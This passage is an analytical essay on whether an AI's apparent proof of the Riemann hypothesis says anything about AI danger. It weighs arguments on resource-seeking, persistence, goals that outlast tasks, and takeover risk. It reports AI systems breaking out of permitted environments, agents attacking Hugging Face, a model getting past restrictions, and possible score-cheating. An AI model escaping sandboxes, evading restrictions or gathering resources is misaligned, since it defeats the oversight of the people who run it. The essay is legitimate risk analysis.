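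Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deduction to induction. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science are fully deductive, and AI has produced major results in both. Physics depends on experiments to decide between theories that are equally possible on paper. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

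Planet Musings concludes from this unevenness that machines that are very good at some things and very bad at others are "somewhat less dangerous", unless somebody also lets them command a robot army or shut down a banking system. On this view, the danger comes from what people connect a system to.

Checkable proofs also affect a system's incentives. It is very hard to get an invalid proof past Lean, so even a model that optimizes only for its score has good reason to produce a valid one, though it may cheat elsewhere.

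But Yudkowsky's fear is based on the same property. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so he expects the methods to carry over to any field where that is possible. This is partly true of AI research. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate or whether new code runs faster, but not so easily whether a line of research is worth pursuing or whether the finished model is safe. AI systems might therefore speed up work on capabilities before they speed up work on safety.

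Some doubt that present systems could make the most original discoveries in any field. The Algorithmic Bridge questions whether their training suits every kind of intellectual work, and notes that solving the Riemann hypothesis is a different achievement from coming up with it, as Riemann did. Claude also does not seem to have invented a new kind of mathematics, which many people had thought the proof would require. But in a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao had allowed for another possibility, a connection between areas of mathematics that nobody had linked. Alpöge's account of combining two quite different ideas fits that description fairly well.

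Häggström heard a similar argument from a colleague at a party less than a week after the proof. The colleague said that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as great as Riemann's. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) answers that AI could hardly have met this standard yet, because a question takes years to become famous and the best models have been doing research-level mathematics for less than a year. He calls the argument an example of moving the goalposts.

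Evidence from outside mathematics also counts against the view that the models' skill is confined to it. The general-purpose model that disproved the unit distance conjecture also broke out of its permitted environment on other tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly capable. Such models may have other limits, but they are skilled in software and computer security, which an agent would need to take computing power.

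If mathematics is special, Snider also loses much of his evidence. It is hard to learn whether a system is trustworthy in a field where honesty is the only way to score well and extra resources help only a little. The proof can't both reveal little about AI in general and show that AI behaves well.

### Where the readings part

#### Goals that outlast the task

A system can take resources during a task without having goals that outlast it. The machine in the thought experiment has one task, which it never treats as finished, and needs only a strong drive to find the proof and no concern for anything else. A system would need goals that outlast the task to stockpile money, conceal its intentions for months, or behave well now to gain power later. Soares's argument shows at most that long tasks require a strong drive during the task. He also claims that an AI's targets may differ from the ones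 its developers trained for, but this does not by itself show that those targets outlast a task.

Chess programs show that a system can pursue a goal reliably without keeping anything for the next task. They steer towards checkmate against any opponent, then start the next game afresh. An agent that works for six weeks, by contrast, may keep files, passwords and running processes. Observers could test whether it behaves like a chess program by giving it two unrelated tasks in a row and checking whether it keeps anything from the first that is of no use for the second. No public account of the six cases describes such a test.

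#### Training for persistence

Snider admires Claude's tenacity, which Soares fears. In August, Claude's readiness to give up looked like a safety feature, but it was also a defect that Sumner had to work around, and Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to remove it. Restraint in a model that gives up easily is not evidence that a more persistent model will show restraint.

The experiments outside mathematics give some support to both sides. OpenAI's long-horizon model got past restrictions at which its predecessors had stopped, as Soares would expect. But in the office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a forbidden shortcut, even when they could not finish the task honestly. This shows that capable models can be skilled at agent tasks and still respect limits. It resembles the reviewer's first way out, in which a wish to act with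 integrity outweighs the wish to finish. None of those tasks lasted nearly as long as six weeks, so it is less clear whether that balance would hold for that long on a theorem that the system had nearly proved.

#### From one model to the next

Snider treats Claude's conduct as a sign of how the next models will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more capable system to face choices its predecessors never had, in which taking control would work.

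Whether capable systems seek resources matters more because capability has been arriving faster than expected. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected in July that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it to take until 2035. A version of Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that it would be resolved within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters saw only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Within about a week of the proof, traders on a prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that somebody would resolve the P versus NP problem before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

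Evidence about one model therefore goes out of date quickly, but not all at once. Suppose a thorough, independent review of one model's records lowered, from 50% to 10%, the probability that the model is disposed to take resources. Suppose each new release has a 20% chance of changing the training so much that the old evidence no longer applies, which would return the probability to 50%. The probability for the next model is then 18% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%). After five releases without another review, it is about 37%.
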